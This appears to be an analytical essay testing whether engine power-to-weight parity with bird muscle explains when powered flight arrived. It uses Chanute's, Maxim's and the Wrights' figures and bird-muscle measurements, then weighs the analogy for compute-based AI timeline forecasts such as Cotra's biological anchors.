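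The dispute lasted for decades. Orville sent the Flyer to the Science Museum in London in 1928. The Smithsonian withdrew its claim for Langley in 1942, and the Flyer returned to the United States in 1948.

### Maxim and Lilienthal

Wright and Wright describe two schools of inventors before 1900. Langley and Maxim concentrated on power, while Lilienthal, Chanute and others concentrated on gliding. The brothers preferred the gliding school, partly because they thought it wasteful to mount expensive engines on "wings which no one knew how to manage".

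Maxim's steam-powered machine of 1894 is the best evidence of what power could do before petrol engines were ready. He spent $100,000 on it. Wilbur Wright thought that the most credible figure for its speed in the final trial was 37 miles per hour, because this fitted his calculations for Maxim's engines and propellers. If the machine had been as efficient as the Flyer apart from its propellers, lifting its 8,000 pounds at that speed would have taken

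(35,600 N ÷ 8.3) × 16.5 m/s ÷ 0.5 = 142 kilowatts

or about 190 horsepower. Maxim's wings were probably worse than the Flyer's, so his engines must have given more than that. The machine ran along a track with guard rails to hold it down, and it lifted hard enough to break free of them. By 1894, then, a rich man could buy enough power to lift nearly four tonnes, nine years before anyone made a controlled flight.

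Lilienthal flew without an engine, getting the little power he needed from his loss of height. The Wrights' 1902 glider, which weighed 257 pounds with its pilot and had a lift-to-drag ratio of 7, used about 1.7 kilowatts at 24 miles per hour, or a little over two horsepower. In that sense, a good glider needed only an engine to fly level. A motor with a few horsepower and almost no weight could have kept such a machine in the air.

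But longer flights would also have exposed Lilienthal to more gusts. Culick points out that swinging his body failed him the first time he needed strong control over pitch. An engine would not have strengthened that control, and its weight would have made the machine harder to balance this way. Maxim had power but no control, and neither man's experience suggests that power was sufficient. Lilienthal lacked an engine and enough control, but his wings worked, which shows that inventors could make progress on wings and balance before engines were ready.

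### The European flyers of 1906 to 1909

The first successful aeroplane pilots in Europe provide the best support for Kokotajlo's argument. In November 1906, Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris with a 50-horsepower engine from the French firm Antoinette. In January 1908, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in a biplane built by the Voisin brothers, also with a 50-horsepower Antoinette engine. Farman's aeroplane had no effective control over roll, so he turned it with the rudder and kept the wings as level as he could.

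The Wrights had made their 24-mile flight of October 1905 on an engine that Hobbs rates at 15 to 21 horsepower. The Europeans were using more than twice as much power to do much less. But even with crude wings and weak control, they were flying soon after light, powerful engines came on sale. This record suggests that people would have been flying by about 1908 even if nobody had heard of the Wrights. We would expect this if engine power determined the decade in which flight began and insight determined only who flew first.

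But the French had heard of the Wrights. Chanute described their gliders to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris in the spring of 1903. The editors' notes to his letter, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, describe what happened next. Chanute published plans of the 1902 glider in the magazine *L'Aérophile* in August 1903. The lawyer Ernest Archdeacon had a glider built from them, with changes to suit French ideas. In 1904, Ferdinand Ferber used this machine to give Gabriel Voisin his first flying lesson. Voisin later built the aeroplane that Farman flew.

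French aviation was only partly a copy of the Wrights' work. Ferber had begun gliding in 1899, under Lilienthal's influence. The French took from the Americans a general layout and the knowledge that somebody had made it work, but they did not adopt the most important part of the Wrights' design, the combined control of roll and heading. Many grasped the value of roll control only after Wilbur flew near Le Mans in August 1908. The following July, Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in a monoplane with warping wings and an engine of about 25 horsepower, half the power of Farman's.

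The European flights are therefore moderate evidence that plentiful power can make up for poor control, at least on short flights in calm weather. Culick's view that somebody else would have invented the aeroplane without the Wrights is plausible, but the flights are weaker evidence of how soon that would have happened, because they were not independent of the Wrights' work. Chanute's report probably saved the French some years of experiments and may also have revived their interest in the problem.

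### A Wright airframe with earlier engines

Another way to test the claim about the decade is to give earlier inventors everything the Wrights knew except how to build a light engine. For level flight, the share of an aircraft's mass that the engine must take up is

engine's share = power needed per kg of aircraft ÷ power per kg of engine

The Flyer and its pilot had a total mass of 340 kg and needed 8,740 watts, or 26 watts per kilogram. Without the pilot, the Flyer weighed 605 pounds, according to Deters, Broughton and Selig (2004). The National Park Service puts the power plant, including its radiator, water and fuel, at a little over 200 pounds. The power plant therefore made up about 27% of the total mass, the pilot 19% and the rest of the machine 54%.

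By Chanute's figures, the lightest steam engines fell from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 between about 1886 and 1901. If that weight fell by the same percentage every year, engines of other dates would have made up these shares of the weight of an aeroplane as efficient as the Flyer.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kg of engine | Share of the aircraft's mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest steam engine, 1880 | 60 or more | 27 or less | 95% or more |
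| Lightest steam engine, 1890 | About 37 | 44 | 59% |
| Lightest steam engine, 1900 | About 11 | 145 | 18% |
| The Wrights' power plant, 1903 | About 17 | 98 | 27% |

In 1880, the engine would have needed nearly all its power to carry itself. In 1890, it would have made up 59% of the aircraft's mass. The wings and frame made up 54% of the Flyer's mass, so together they and the engine would have exceeded the aircraft's total mass, even without a pilot. By 1900, the engine would have been lighter than the Wrights needed it to be.

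On this trend, steam engines matched the Wrights' power plant in about 1896 or 1897. A larger machine could have flown with a somewhat worse engine, because the pilot would have been a smaller share of its mass. But if the frame still took up 54% of the mass, no machine of any size could have flown before about 1892. Maxim lifted his enormous machine in 1894, which fits these dates.

The estimate rests on only two figures, and the power ratings of the time were often unreliable. Hobbs notes that most published figures for petrol engines came from a formula based on the engine's size and speed, not from a test. In June 1903, Wilbur checked a rating of 16 to 18 horsepower for the engine in one of Santos-Dumont's airships. He calculated about 10 horsepower from the propeller's thrust and about 8 from the airship's drag. He added that American engine builders thought French motors gave little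 more than half their rated power. Kokotajlo's graph may be based partly on published ratings, which could make some engines look better than they were.

If Chanute's figures were also too good by a factor of two, steam engines would not have reached the Wrights' level until about 1902. But Manly's work suggests that light enough petrol engines existed before then. According to Daily Kos' *The Langley Aerodrome A*, an early version of his engine produced 12 horsepower by September 1900 and 18 by March 1901. The final version, with bigger cylinders and lighter materials, weighed 120 pounds without accessories, so the early one was probably light enough for the Flyer. If so, someone with the Wrights' airframe could have flown by late 1900, and perhaps several years earlier with steam.

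These dates show that more than a lack of knowledge held flight back. If the Wrights had finished their work on wings and control in 1880, they would have had an excellent glider, but no engine of that decade was powerful enough to keep it in level flight.

They also count against the strict version of the claim about the decade. Engines probably became good enough for a Wright-quality machine sometime between the early 1890s and 1900, so flight could have come in the 1890s if somebody had understood wings, propellers and control by then. Nobody did, and flight came three to eleven years after engines were ready.

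A defender of Kokotajlo could reply that people solved these problems when they did because engines were improving. Chanute's remark that engineers used to give up for lack of a light engine supports this, and Wright and Wright remember 1885 to 1900 as a time of "unexampled activity". But the argument explains less convincingly why the people who made the most progress took up the work. Lilienthal published his wing measurements in 1889, when engines were still too heavy, and news of his death in a glider got the Wrights interested in flight.

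Engine power was necessary for flight but not sufficient. It only partly determined the decade in which people first flew, because engines set the earliest possible date but not how long people would take after that. The wait was short, partly because the gliding school had started work on wings and balance without waiting for an engine.

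## Is bird muscle the right threshold, and could anyone have used it in advance?

Engines probably became light enough for a Wright-quality aeroplane between the early 1890s and 1900. Kokotajlo's rule instead gets its date from the power of bird muscle. This works only if bird muscle has a reasonably definite power and aeroplanes need about the same. To count as a forecast, the rule must also be something somebody could have applied before 1903.

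### How much power bird muscle gives

The Flyer's engine produced about 110 watts per kilogram, assuming a commonly quoted weight of 180 pounds. The figure ranges from 98 to 140 depending on how much of the power plant one counts.

Most of a bird's power comes from the pectoralis, the large breast muscle that pulls the wing down. During cruising flight, it typically produces 60 to 150 watts per kilogram of muscle. The power-to-weight ratio of the Flyer's engine falls well inside that range, so Kokotajlo was right that the engine and bird muscle were close.

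Take-off is different. *Muscle designed for maximum short term power* (Askew and Marsh, 2002) describes two measurements of the blue-breasted quail, a small ground bird that escapes predators by taking off steeply. Researchers filmed the birds and calculated that they needed 390 watts per kilogram of muscle to climb, accelerate and overcome drag. They also recorded how the muscle changed length in live birds, then made bundles of muscle fibres repeat those movements in the laboratory. The fibres produced about 350 watts per kilogram on average and 433 at most.

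According to Askew (2023), this is the highest power anyone has measured in a muscle over a whole cycle of contraction, and it peaks at 1,200 watts per kilogram within each wingbeat. The quail can't sustain this power because its muscle is mostly contractile material, which leaves little room for the structures that supply energy during long efforts. The bird tires almost at once and continues its escape on foot.

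Measurements disagree even for one species. Deetjen, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Small deviations in kinematics and body form dictate muscle performances*, measured the air forces that doves produced just after take-off while cameras tracked the shape of their wings. They calculated 182 to 232 watts per kilogram of muscle, depending on how much energy a tendon stores to help raise the wing. They also compared earlier studies of birds flying at similar speeds. Three of pigeons found 108, 207 and 273 watts per kilogram, and three of magpies found 68, 85 and 308. Deetjen and colleagues suspect that much of the scatter arises because the gauges used to infer a muscle's force from the bending of a bone are hard to calibrate.

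Kokotajlo allowed for a factor-of-two error in his muscle figure, but the magpie figures alone differ by a factor of 4.5.

### How the date of parity moves

Turning these figures into dates requires a record of engine weights, which Chanute gave in 1894 in the *Conclusion* of *Progress in Flying Machines*, his survey of earlier attempts to fly. The lightest steam engines in use in 1890 weighed 60 pounds per horsepower with their boilers, or 27 watts per kilogram. Gas engines weighed 88 pounds per horsepower and electric motors 130. By 1894, the Australian inventor Lawrence Hargrave had built a steam engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower (154 watts per kilogram), and Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8 (205 watts per kilogram).

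This improvement is much faster than the one Chanute described in 1901, a fall from 60 pounds to 10 over fifteen years. The difference may be due to which engines he counted, since Hargrave and Maxim built theirs specially for flying machines. The table shows when a steady improvement over those fifteen years, extended where necessary, would have reached each standard, and a date by which a particular engine had reached it.

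| Standard | Watts per kg of muscle | Parity on the steady trend | An engine that had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, lowest study | 68 | 1894 | Hargrave's, by 1894 |
| Pigeon, lowest study | 108 | 1897 | Hargrave's, by 1894 |
| Mallard | 175 | 1901 | Maxim's, by 1894 |
| Dove in slow flight, highest estimate | 232 | 1904 | Manly's, probably by 1901 |
| Blue-breasted quail at take-off | 400 | 1908 | Manly's, by 1903 |

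On the steady trend, each doubling of the standard delays parity by about six years. A forecaster who allowed for a factor of two either way, as Kokotajlo did, would have had a range of about twelve years. That range is narrow enough to predict flight around the turn of the century, but too wide to choose between the 1890s and the 1900s. Judged by the individual engines, parity with cruising birds came at least nine years before the Wrights flew.

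Chanute's 1894 figures also bear on when a Wright airframe could have flown. The Wrights' complete power plant weighed about 17 pounds per horsepower, twice as much as Maxim's engine. If Maxim's figure is sound and leaves enough allowance for water and fuel, engines were light enough by 1894, near the early end of the range.

A forecaster could also have compared whole birds with whole machines. Flight muscles make up 15% to 26% of body mass in ground birds that take off fast, and the pectoralis muscles make up about 18% in Deetjen's doves, so the figures per kilogram of bird are much lower than those per kilogram of muscle. They also depend on how the bird flies.

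| Flyer | Power per kg of total mass |
|---|---|
| Barn swallow at 10 metres per second | 5.6 W |
| Pigeon, Chanute's estimate | 21 W |
| Dove just after take-off | 33 to 42 W |
| Hummingbird, hovering | 55 W |
| Wright Flyer, power needed from the engine | 26 W |
| Maxim's machine of 1894 | 39 W or more |

In *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*, Macías-Torres, Friman and colleagues (2026) calculated the swallow's figure from the movement of air behind birds in a wind tunnel. The hummingbird's figure comes from a computer simulation cited in *Field Flight Dynamics of Hummingbirds during Territory Encroachment and Defense*. By this measure, Maxim had passed the pigeon, and perhaps the dove, by 1894, but his machine could not make a controlled flight.

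The threshold also depends on whether one measures the work a bird does or the energy it uses. Macías-Torres and colleagues found that a swallow turns at most about 7% of its energy into useful work on the air. A naturalist who estimated power from the swallow's food instead of its flight would have arrived at about 86 watts per kilogram of bird, fifteen times the figure for mechanical work.

### Why birds and aeroplanes need similar power

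The rough match in 1903 was not pure luck. Birds and aeroplanes fly in the same air, and the formula for level flight applies to both. Dividing the useful power by mass gives

power per kg of total mass = g × V ÷ (L/D)

A light bird and a heavy aeroplane with the same speed and L/D need the same power per kilogram.

For example, thrush nightingales, which are small songbirds, put an average of about 8.4 watts per kilogram into the air in the same wind tunnel as the swallows. The measurements imply an effective lift-to-drag ratio of about 9 at about 8 metres per second, close to the Flyer's 8.3. The Flyer needed nearly twice as much useful power, 16 watts per kilogram, mainly because it flew nearly twice as fast, at 13.7 metres per second.

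To get from there to the power of the muscle or engine itself, divide by its share of the total mass. A bird as efficient as the nightingale but as fast as the Flyer would need about 15 watts per kilogram of bird. If its flight muscles made up 18% of its mass, as a dove's do, they would have to give

15 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 80 watts per kilogram of muscle

The Flyer lost over a third of its engine's power in its chains and propellers, so it needed 26 watts per kilogram of aircraft. Its power plant made up 27% of its mass and had to give

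26 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 96 watts per kilogram of power plant

The aeroplane needed more power per kilogram of total mass than a bird, but a larger share of its mass went to producing that power. These differences nearly cancelled, so its engine had to produce about as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. The laws of flight did not guarantee such a close match, but they made a hundredfold difference unlikely for a machine that flew like a bird.

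The speeds were similar partly by design. Chanute advised builders to keep the ratio of wing area to weight within the range of fast-flying birds, from 3.62 square feet per pound for a swallow to 0.44 for a male duck. The Flyer had 510 square feet of wing for 750 pounds, or 0.68 square feet per pound. A machine with duck-like wing loading has to fly at roughly a duck's speed, which also brings its power needs closer to a duck's.

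Evolution also gives a reason to expect birds to have roughly the muscle that flight requires. Muscle takes energy to grow and carry, so a bird that only cruises gains little from having far more than it needs. But the quail could mislead a forecaster, because its muscle reflects the demands of escaping predators more than those of staying in the air.

### Flying on human muscle

People can fly under their own power, so bird muscle does not mark a physical minimum for flight. Kokotajlo estimated that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, even at a fit person's peak effort.

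On 23 August 1977, the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor around a figure-of-eight course in California. A team led by the engineer Paul MacCready designed it to win a prize that the industrialist Henry Kremer first offered in 1959. On 12 June 1979, Allen pedalled its successor, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel in just under three hours.

Both machines had a wingspan of about 29 metres, more than twice the Flyer's, but weighed only about 32 kilograms without the pilot. At 5 metres per second with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, such an aircraft needs

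9.8 × 5 ÷ 20 = 2.45 watts of useful power per kilogram of total mass

With Allen aboard, the total mass was about 95 kilograms, so the propeller had to deliver about 230 watts of useful power. If the propeller and its drive passed on 80% of his power, he had to supply about 290 watts, which a strong cyclist can keep up for a long time. That is about 3.1 watts per kilogram of aircraft and pilot, an eighth of what the Flyer's engine had to supply per kilogram.

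| What changed from the Flyer | Effect on the power needed per kg of total mass |
|---|---|
| Speed, from 13.7 to 5 metres per second | 2.7 times less |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, from 8.3 to 20 | 2.4 times less |
| Share of power turned into push, from 63% to 80% | 1.3 times less |
| All three together | 8.4 times less |

The pilot also made up about 65% of the total mass, compared with about 27% for the Flyer's power plant. Allen produced less than 5 watts per kilogram of body mass, a twentieth of what the Wrights' power plant had to deliver. If half his body was muscle, he produced about 9 watts per kilogram of muscle. Good design made flight possible with roughly a tenth of bird muscle's power per kilogram.

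An aircraft like the Condor flies so slowly that a headwind of 5 metres per second (11 miles per hour) brings it to a standstill over the ground, whereas the Wrights took off into a wind more than twice as strong. Its designers also had thin plastic film, and for the Albatross they had carbon fibre. Nobody had either material in 1903, so an inventor in 1890 who lacked a good engine could not have built a Condor instead. The threshold could be moved in principle, but moving it this far took another seventy years of progress in materials and aerodynamics.

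The Condor won its prize thirteen months after Moravec had cited human-powered flight as an example of flying without enough power. When he revised his essay in 1978, he added a chess result from March 1977 but left the remark about flight unchanged. He had called such flight difficult, not impossible, and the prize had gone unclaimed for eighteen years, which supports his description. Pedal-powered aircraft had made straight flights since 1961, but none had completed the prize course before the Condor. Weak engines made flight much harder and delayed it, but did not rule it out.

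Kokotajlo also inferred from the weakness of human muscle that the engines of the first aeroplanes may have been the first to be much better than a person at powering a flying machine. That date is probably too late for long flights, because the steam engines of 1890 already gave 27 watts per kilogram, three times as much as Allen's muscles.

### The argument from the heaviest birds

In 1888, some forecasters used birds to argue that powered flight would never come. Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, gave the clearest version of this argument in Popular Science, and a newspaper reprinted it.

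1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds can fly. Nature has tried its utmost to pass this limit and failed.
2. An animal's body is a far more effective machine than any that people can hope to build, so a flying machine cannot weigh more than 50 pounds either.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, so it is impossible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and LeConte had noticed something real about size. Suppose a designer enlarges a flyer without changing its shape or materials. Its mass m grows with the cube of its length and its wing area with the square, so each square metre of wing has to hold up more weight. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the larger flyer must go faster:

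V² ∝ mass ÷ wing area ∝ length, so V ∝ m^(1/6)

If the lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) stays the same, the power needed per kilogram is proportional to speed, so it also grows with mass as m^(1/6). A flyer ten times as heavy needs about 1.5 times as much power per kilogram.

Muscle, meanwhile, produces less power per kilogram in larger birds. In the simplest theory, which Askew describes, each kilogram of muscle does the same work in every contraction, so its power depends on how often it contracts. Measurements fit this up to about 15 to 25 contractions a second, after which power falls. Large birds beat their wings much more slowly than that, so slower beats mean less power for them. If the maximum wingbeat frequency is inversely proportional to length, the power available per kilogram of muscle falls as m^(−1/3).

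Among living birds, the heavier ones generally have more trouble taking off. *Effects of Body Size on Take-Off Flight Performance in the Phasianidae (Aves)* cites studies of small songbirds and pigeons in which heavier birds accelerated or climbed more slowly at take-off. Swans need more room to take off than teal, which can use small ponds.

A 350-pound machine has 7 times the mass of a 50-pound bird. It needs 7^(1/6), or 1.4 times, as much power per kilogram, but scaled-up muscle would provide only 7^(−1/3), or about half, as much. The enlarged bird would fall short by a factor of 2.6, so LeConte was right that enlarging a bird would not work.

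LeConte's second premise was wrong, because an engine does not have to beat in time with a wing. The Wrights' Flyer, which weighed fifteen times his limit, had an engine that turned at about a thousand revolutions a minute and drove the propellers at a lower speed through chains and sprockets. A machine of the size LeConte considered needed 40% more power per kilogram than his largest bird. By 1894, six years after his article, Maxim's engine exceeded the cruising power of bird muscle by more than 40%.

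The first premise has also weakened. The largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles of the dinosaur age, probably weighed around 200 kilograms, so the limit inferred from living birds does not hold even for other animals.

### Newcomb's doubts about existing means

Simon Newcomb, a prominent American astronomer, made a related argument in McClure's Magazine in 1901 and returned to the subject in The Independent in October 1903, two months before the Wrights flew. He doubted that people could fly with the materials and power sources they had, and thought it would probably take a new metal or a new force. He did not claim that flight would always be impossible.

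One of his reasons was the same relation between length, area and weight. A machine twice as long has twice the weight on each square metre of wing. He therefore expected small machines to succeed first, and imagined a watchmaker building one that could carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The arithmetic is correct, but the penalty is smaller than it looks because the larger machine can fly faster. Doubling the weight carried by each square metre of wing requires √2 times the speed, and therefore about 41% more power per kilogram. That is a substantial increase, but engines that are improving several-fold within a decade can supply it. The designer can also change the machine's shape, as the Wrights did by stacking two wings and bracing them with wires.

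Chanute had started from the same relation in 1894 and drawn a more useful conclusion. He advised experimenters to build the smallest machine that could carry one person, because larger machines have less weight to spare for an engine.

Newcomb also asked how a flyer could stop, since an aeroplane that loses its speed loses its support. Lilienthal had already solved this problem in his glides. A pilot approaching the ground raises the nose, which maintains lift as the machine slows, and touches down before the wing stalls.

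The Wrights built the Flyer from spruce, ash, cloth and steel wire, with a petrol engine that was mediocre for its date, so it needed no new metal or force. LeConte had treated the limits of birds as limits on machines, and Newcomb had treated a penalty that grows with size as prohibitive. Neither calculated how much power a one-person machine would need and compared it with the best engines available.

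### Cayley's rule before the aeroplane

Other people proposed something much closer to Kokotajlo's rule. In 1809, the English engineer George Cayley wrote that mechanical flight needed an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He thought such an engine was within reach and expected people to fly soon. He relied on this threshold and a hopeful view of steam and gas engines, with no trend to extrapolate, and his forecast was more than ninety years early.

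Cayley did not say exactly which muscle an engine had to beat. Human power is a low standard. All three kinds of motor in Chanute's list for 1890 had already passed Allen's 9 watts per kilogram, and steam engines may have done so decades earlier. Using cruising birds as the standard gives a date in the 1890s, and using birds taking off gives one between about 1901 and 1908. The rule could therefore have given almost any date from the middle of the nineteenth century to a few years after the Wrights' first flight.

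In an 1853 letter to Scientific American, printed as *Flying*, a reader proposed a more definite test. The reader wanted naturalists to measure the ratio of power to weight in flying birds, so that engineers could check any proposed flying ship against it. A machine with a lower ratio, the reader wrote, "must inevitably fail to sustain itself in the air". As far as the reader knew, nobody had measured the ratio in birds. The editor liked the idea but added that one should also compare a bird's food with a machine's fuel.

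The letter shows that the idea was available fifty years before the Flyer, although its writer wanted to rule out hopeless projects, not to predict a date. The test compared whole birds with whole machines, and in that form it is wrong, because the Condor flew on 3.1 watts per kilogram, while Chanute's pigeon needed 21 and even an efficient swallow needs 5.6.

In 1869, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* proposed another standard from nature, the goose quill. It argued that people could make up for their weak chest muscles by also using their legs and arms, but that "man will not fly" until someone discovered a material as strong, stiff and light as a quill. In 1894 Chanute still thought a quill was stronger than an equal weight of steel, yet the Wrights later flew with wood and cloth. The article was wrong about aeroplanes with engines, but it described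 fairly well what human-powered flight would need, which was leg power and very light materials.

By 1894, Chanute had all the numbers that the parity rule requires. He estimated that bird muscle gives one horsepower for every 20 pounds in ordinary flight, or 82 watts per kilogram, and briefly one for every 5 or 6 pounds while rising, or about 270 to 330 watts per kilogram. Both estimates agree well with modern measurements. Hargrave's and Maxim's engines had already passed the figure for ordinary flight but not the one for rising. If Chanute had taken ordinary flight as his standard and allowed a few years for the details, as Kokotajlo's Shorty does, he would have predicted powered flight in the late 1890s, about five years too early but far better than LeConte or Newcomb did.

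But the rule would have given him almost no warning. Engines had already matched cruising birds by the time he wrote, and in 1890 the lightest steam engines in use still fell short by a factor of three. To predict flight, a forecaster in 1890 would have needed to know the threshold and also foresee a sudden improvement in engines.

Chanute did not use parity to predict a date. He worked out what an aeroplane could carry from experiments with models and test wings. He estimated that each horsepower could hold up 100 pounds in level flight and that the engine and its accessories could take half of that, which allowed 50 pounds per horsepower. The Flyer did worse on both counts, holding up 64 pounds per horsepower and giving 27% of its weight to the power plant:

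64 × 0.27 ≈ 17 pounds per horsepower

Chanute expected success with motors weighing 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower, partly because a machine needs more power to rise than to fly level. He calculated this target from lift, drag and the weight of the frame, and it was close to what the Wrights used. Bird muscle provided a rough check on the calculation, but a forecaster with good wing tests did not need it.

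The best-informed observer of his time, he also saw that an engine would not be enough, even though engines had already reached parity with bird muscle. He divided flight into ten problems, including propulsion, materials, balance, steering, taking off and landing. Inventors had long considered the motor the hardest, he wrote, but steam engines now seemed light enough to make a start. Balance had become "the most important and difficult of those remaining to be solved".

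### How much the choice owes to hindsight

Kokotajlo chose his key variable, power for weight, after the event, but it had been identified by Cayley and in the letter of 1853, long before anyone could have known when powered flight would arrive. They had a physical reason, since a flyer that runs short of power sinks. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kokotajlo chose the variable because it fits.

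The flight example supports the choice of variable better than the exact threshold. Kokotajlo compared engines with muscle rather than whole machines with whole birds, and he took his value for muscle from a single species. The resulting bar on his graph is close to the date of the first flight, but equally reasonable choices put parity well before 1894 or, on the steady trend, as late as 1908. He also had to explain only the standard that succeeded. A reader in 1890 would have come across the goose quill and the 50-pound bird as standards too, each supported by an argument that sounded scientific.

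That reader could have rejected LeConte's limit by asking why a machine should share it, and could have kept power as the variable because the same formula for level flight applies to birds and machines. Someone with some understanding of how flight works could therefore have chosen the right variable in advance, but bird muscle would have given only a rough figure for the threshold.

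## Does computation do for AI what engine power did for flight?

Power was a reasonable variable to watch before 1903 because the same power formula applies to birds and aeroplanes. Cotra's method relies on compute to link brains and computers in the same way, but flight and AI differ at almost every step of the comparison.

| | Flight | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Staying level in the air | Doing most of the work that people do |
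| How much of the resource the task needs | m g V ÷ (L/D), for anything with wings | No known formula |
| How well people know nature's figure | Within a factor of a few | Within about four orders of magnitude |
| What the resource pays for | Flying | Training a system and running it |
| What better design can save | About a factor of ten, in human-powered aircraft | Unknown, but the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude |
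| What no amount of the resource can replace | Control | Possibly nothing, if a large enough search could repeat evolution |

### Is there a formula for intelligence?

The flight formula uses only a flyer's weight, speed and lift-to-drag ratio, and an inventor can measure all three with a glider before anyone has built a suitable engine.

Computer science has comparable formulas for some narrow tasks. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing two at a time needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million names. Nobody has proved anything similar for holding a conversation or running a company. The same task can also take very different amounts of compute, depending on the method. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, but this would take far more compute than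 exists. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 by using neural networks to pick out promising moves.

The nearest thing AI has to the flight formula is a scaling law, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In its simplest form,

prediction error = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

where C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers measure for one design of network. Another design has other constants, so a scaling law is more like a table of lift for one family of wings. It also predicts how well a model will guess the next word of a text, and nobody knows how good those guesses must be before the model can do a particular job.

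Computation is also harder than power to compare between animals and machines. A watt of useful power does the same work on the air whether it comes from a pigeon or an engine. A brain does not perform floating-point operations, so Carlsmith had to estimate how many a computer would need to do the brain's job, and that number depends on software that nobody had written.

Defenders of the anchors can cite circumstantial evidence, though not a law. AI systems have improved steadily as their compute has grown. They became good at recognising images and speech, which animals evolved to do well, around the time computers came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. There is therefore more reason to think that compute matters than that the brain's 20-watt power consumption does. This evidence supports using compute as the variable, but not any particular threshold.

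### Training and running

An engine supplies the power to fly, but the Wrights learned how to fly with kites, gliders and a wind tunnel, none of which needed an aircraft engine. An AI system uses computation both to learn and to run, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two amounts to compare with the brain.

The choice can change the conclusion completely. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 explainer mentions a Japanese supercomputer that could perform 10^17 FLOP per second, ten times the speed at which Cotra's model would run. If running speed were what counted, human-level AI was already overdue. The same machine would take

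10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds

or about four months, to perform the lifetime anchor's compute. Training even the cheapest of the neural network anchors, at 10^30 FLOP, would take it about 300,000 years.

Kokotajlo's comparison with bird muscle concerns the power needed to operate a system, not to develop it. The flight equivalent of Cotra's evolution anchor would be all the energy that animals spent while evolving wings, and nobody suggested that powered flight had to wait for engines that could supply that much.

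### How much knowledge can save

Good design and light materials let human-powered aircraft fly on about an eighth of the Flyer's engine power per kilogram. The corresponding saving in AI could be far larger. Cotra's lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, takes the brain's inborn design as given and counts only what one person computes while growing up. The highest, the evolution anchor, differs mainly in also counting evolution's search for that design. The ratio between them, 10^41 ÷ 10^24 = 10^17, is therefore a rough estimate of how much more computation someone would need if they had to find the design by blind search.

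Such a wide range weakens the comparison with flight less than it seems to, because the effect on a date also depends on how fast the resource is growing. By Chanute's figures, steam engines became six times lighter for their power in fifteen years, a rate of one order of magnitude in about 19 years. Effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, has recently grown about 10.7 times a year, or one order of magnitude a year. At that pace, 17 orders of magnitude would take less than 17 years. Growth that fast would run into limits on money and electricity before then, so the real range of dates is wider. Even so, an error of several orders of magnitude would shift an AI forecast by no more years than an error of a factor of two or three would have shifted a forecast by Chanute.

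### Do better methods follow from more compute?

Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge about building minds. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, gave the main reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In his account, progress comes from compute, research labour and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. More compute also leads to better methods, because researchers can run more experiments and some methods are worth using only on large machines. He concluded that a forecast should include all three inputs but concentrate on compute, which had changed most.

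Shulman cited several kinds of evidence, including tests of old and new programs on old and new computers and the effect of making graphics chips available for general computing. He thought this evidence tended to show that hardware contributed more orders of magnitude of improvement than software.

Vanessa Kosoy objected that slow growth in the number of researchers does not mean slow growth in knowledge. "Labor held constant is not the same as algorithms held constant," she wrote. There were only two Wright brothers throughout 1899 to 1903, for example, but they knew far more by the end. She also proposed a test: if compute matters most, old methods with a reasonable amount of extra compute should match new ones. But it seemed absurd that any such amount would let Eliza, a scripted chatbot of the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

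Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only over a certain range, after which the gains shrink quickly. Within the range of an old algorithm, a new one may be only slightly better. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of compute that the old one cannot use. The best performance available is then

performance(C) = the largest of f₁(C), f₂(C), f₃(C), ...

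where each f is the curve for one known algorithm. As C grows, researchers move from one curve to the next. Xu gave compute most of the credit for the resulting progress, although new algorithms were what "unlocked" it.

Flight also had methods that worked only over a limited range of glider sizes, such as Lilienthal's way of balancing by swinging his body. Wing warping extended that range, but someone had to invent it, and building larger gliders was not enough. Xu's account assumes that researchers find the next method soon after they can use it, as Kosoy noticed. She also found it suspicious that one smooth curve should connect very different algorithms.

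Kosoy's most serious objection concerned the neural network anchors, which receive most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. If every algorithm has a limited range, the methods of 2020 might soon reach their limits. Cotra's formula would then give the cost of a system that does not work, and the method that replaces it might need a very different amount of compute. Xu replied that forecasters could convert the compute of later years into its 2020 equivalent at a fairly predictable rate, but he admitted that it would be hard to estimate how much 2020 compute transformative AI needs. Kosoy doubted that this quantity was meaningful if 2020 methods could not produce transformative AI with any realistic amount of compute.

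In the discussion, Cotra defined the compute requirement for a task in a given year by supposing that a good research team, about as large as AlphaGo's, has a few years and as much money as it wants. The requirement is the amount of compute the team would buy to carry out the best plan it could find. The team may invent methods as it goes, so the definition does not assume that it enlarges an existing program. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. Her definition answers Kosoy's question about what the requirement means, but nobody can perform the experiment, so the number is still a judgement.

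### Chess engines

Chess allows a cleaner test, because old programs still run and games give a clear measure of strength. Christiano compared Fritz, the computer champion of 1995, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. He avoided later versions that use neural networks, because training those takes a lot of compute in advance.

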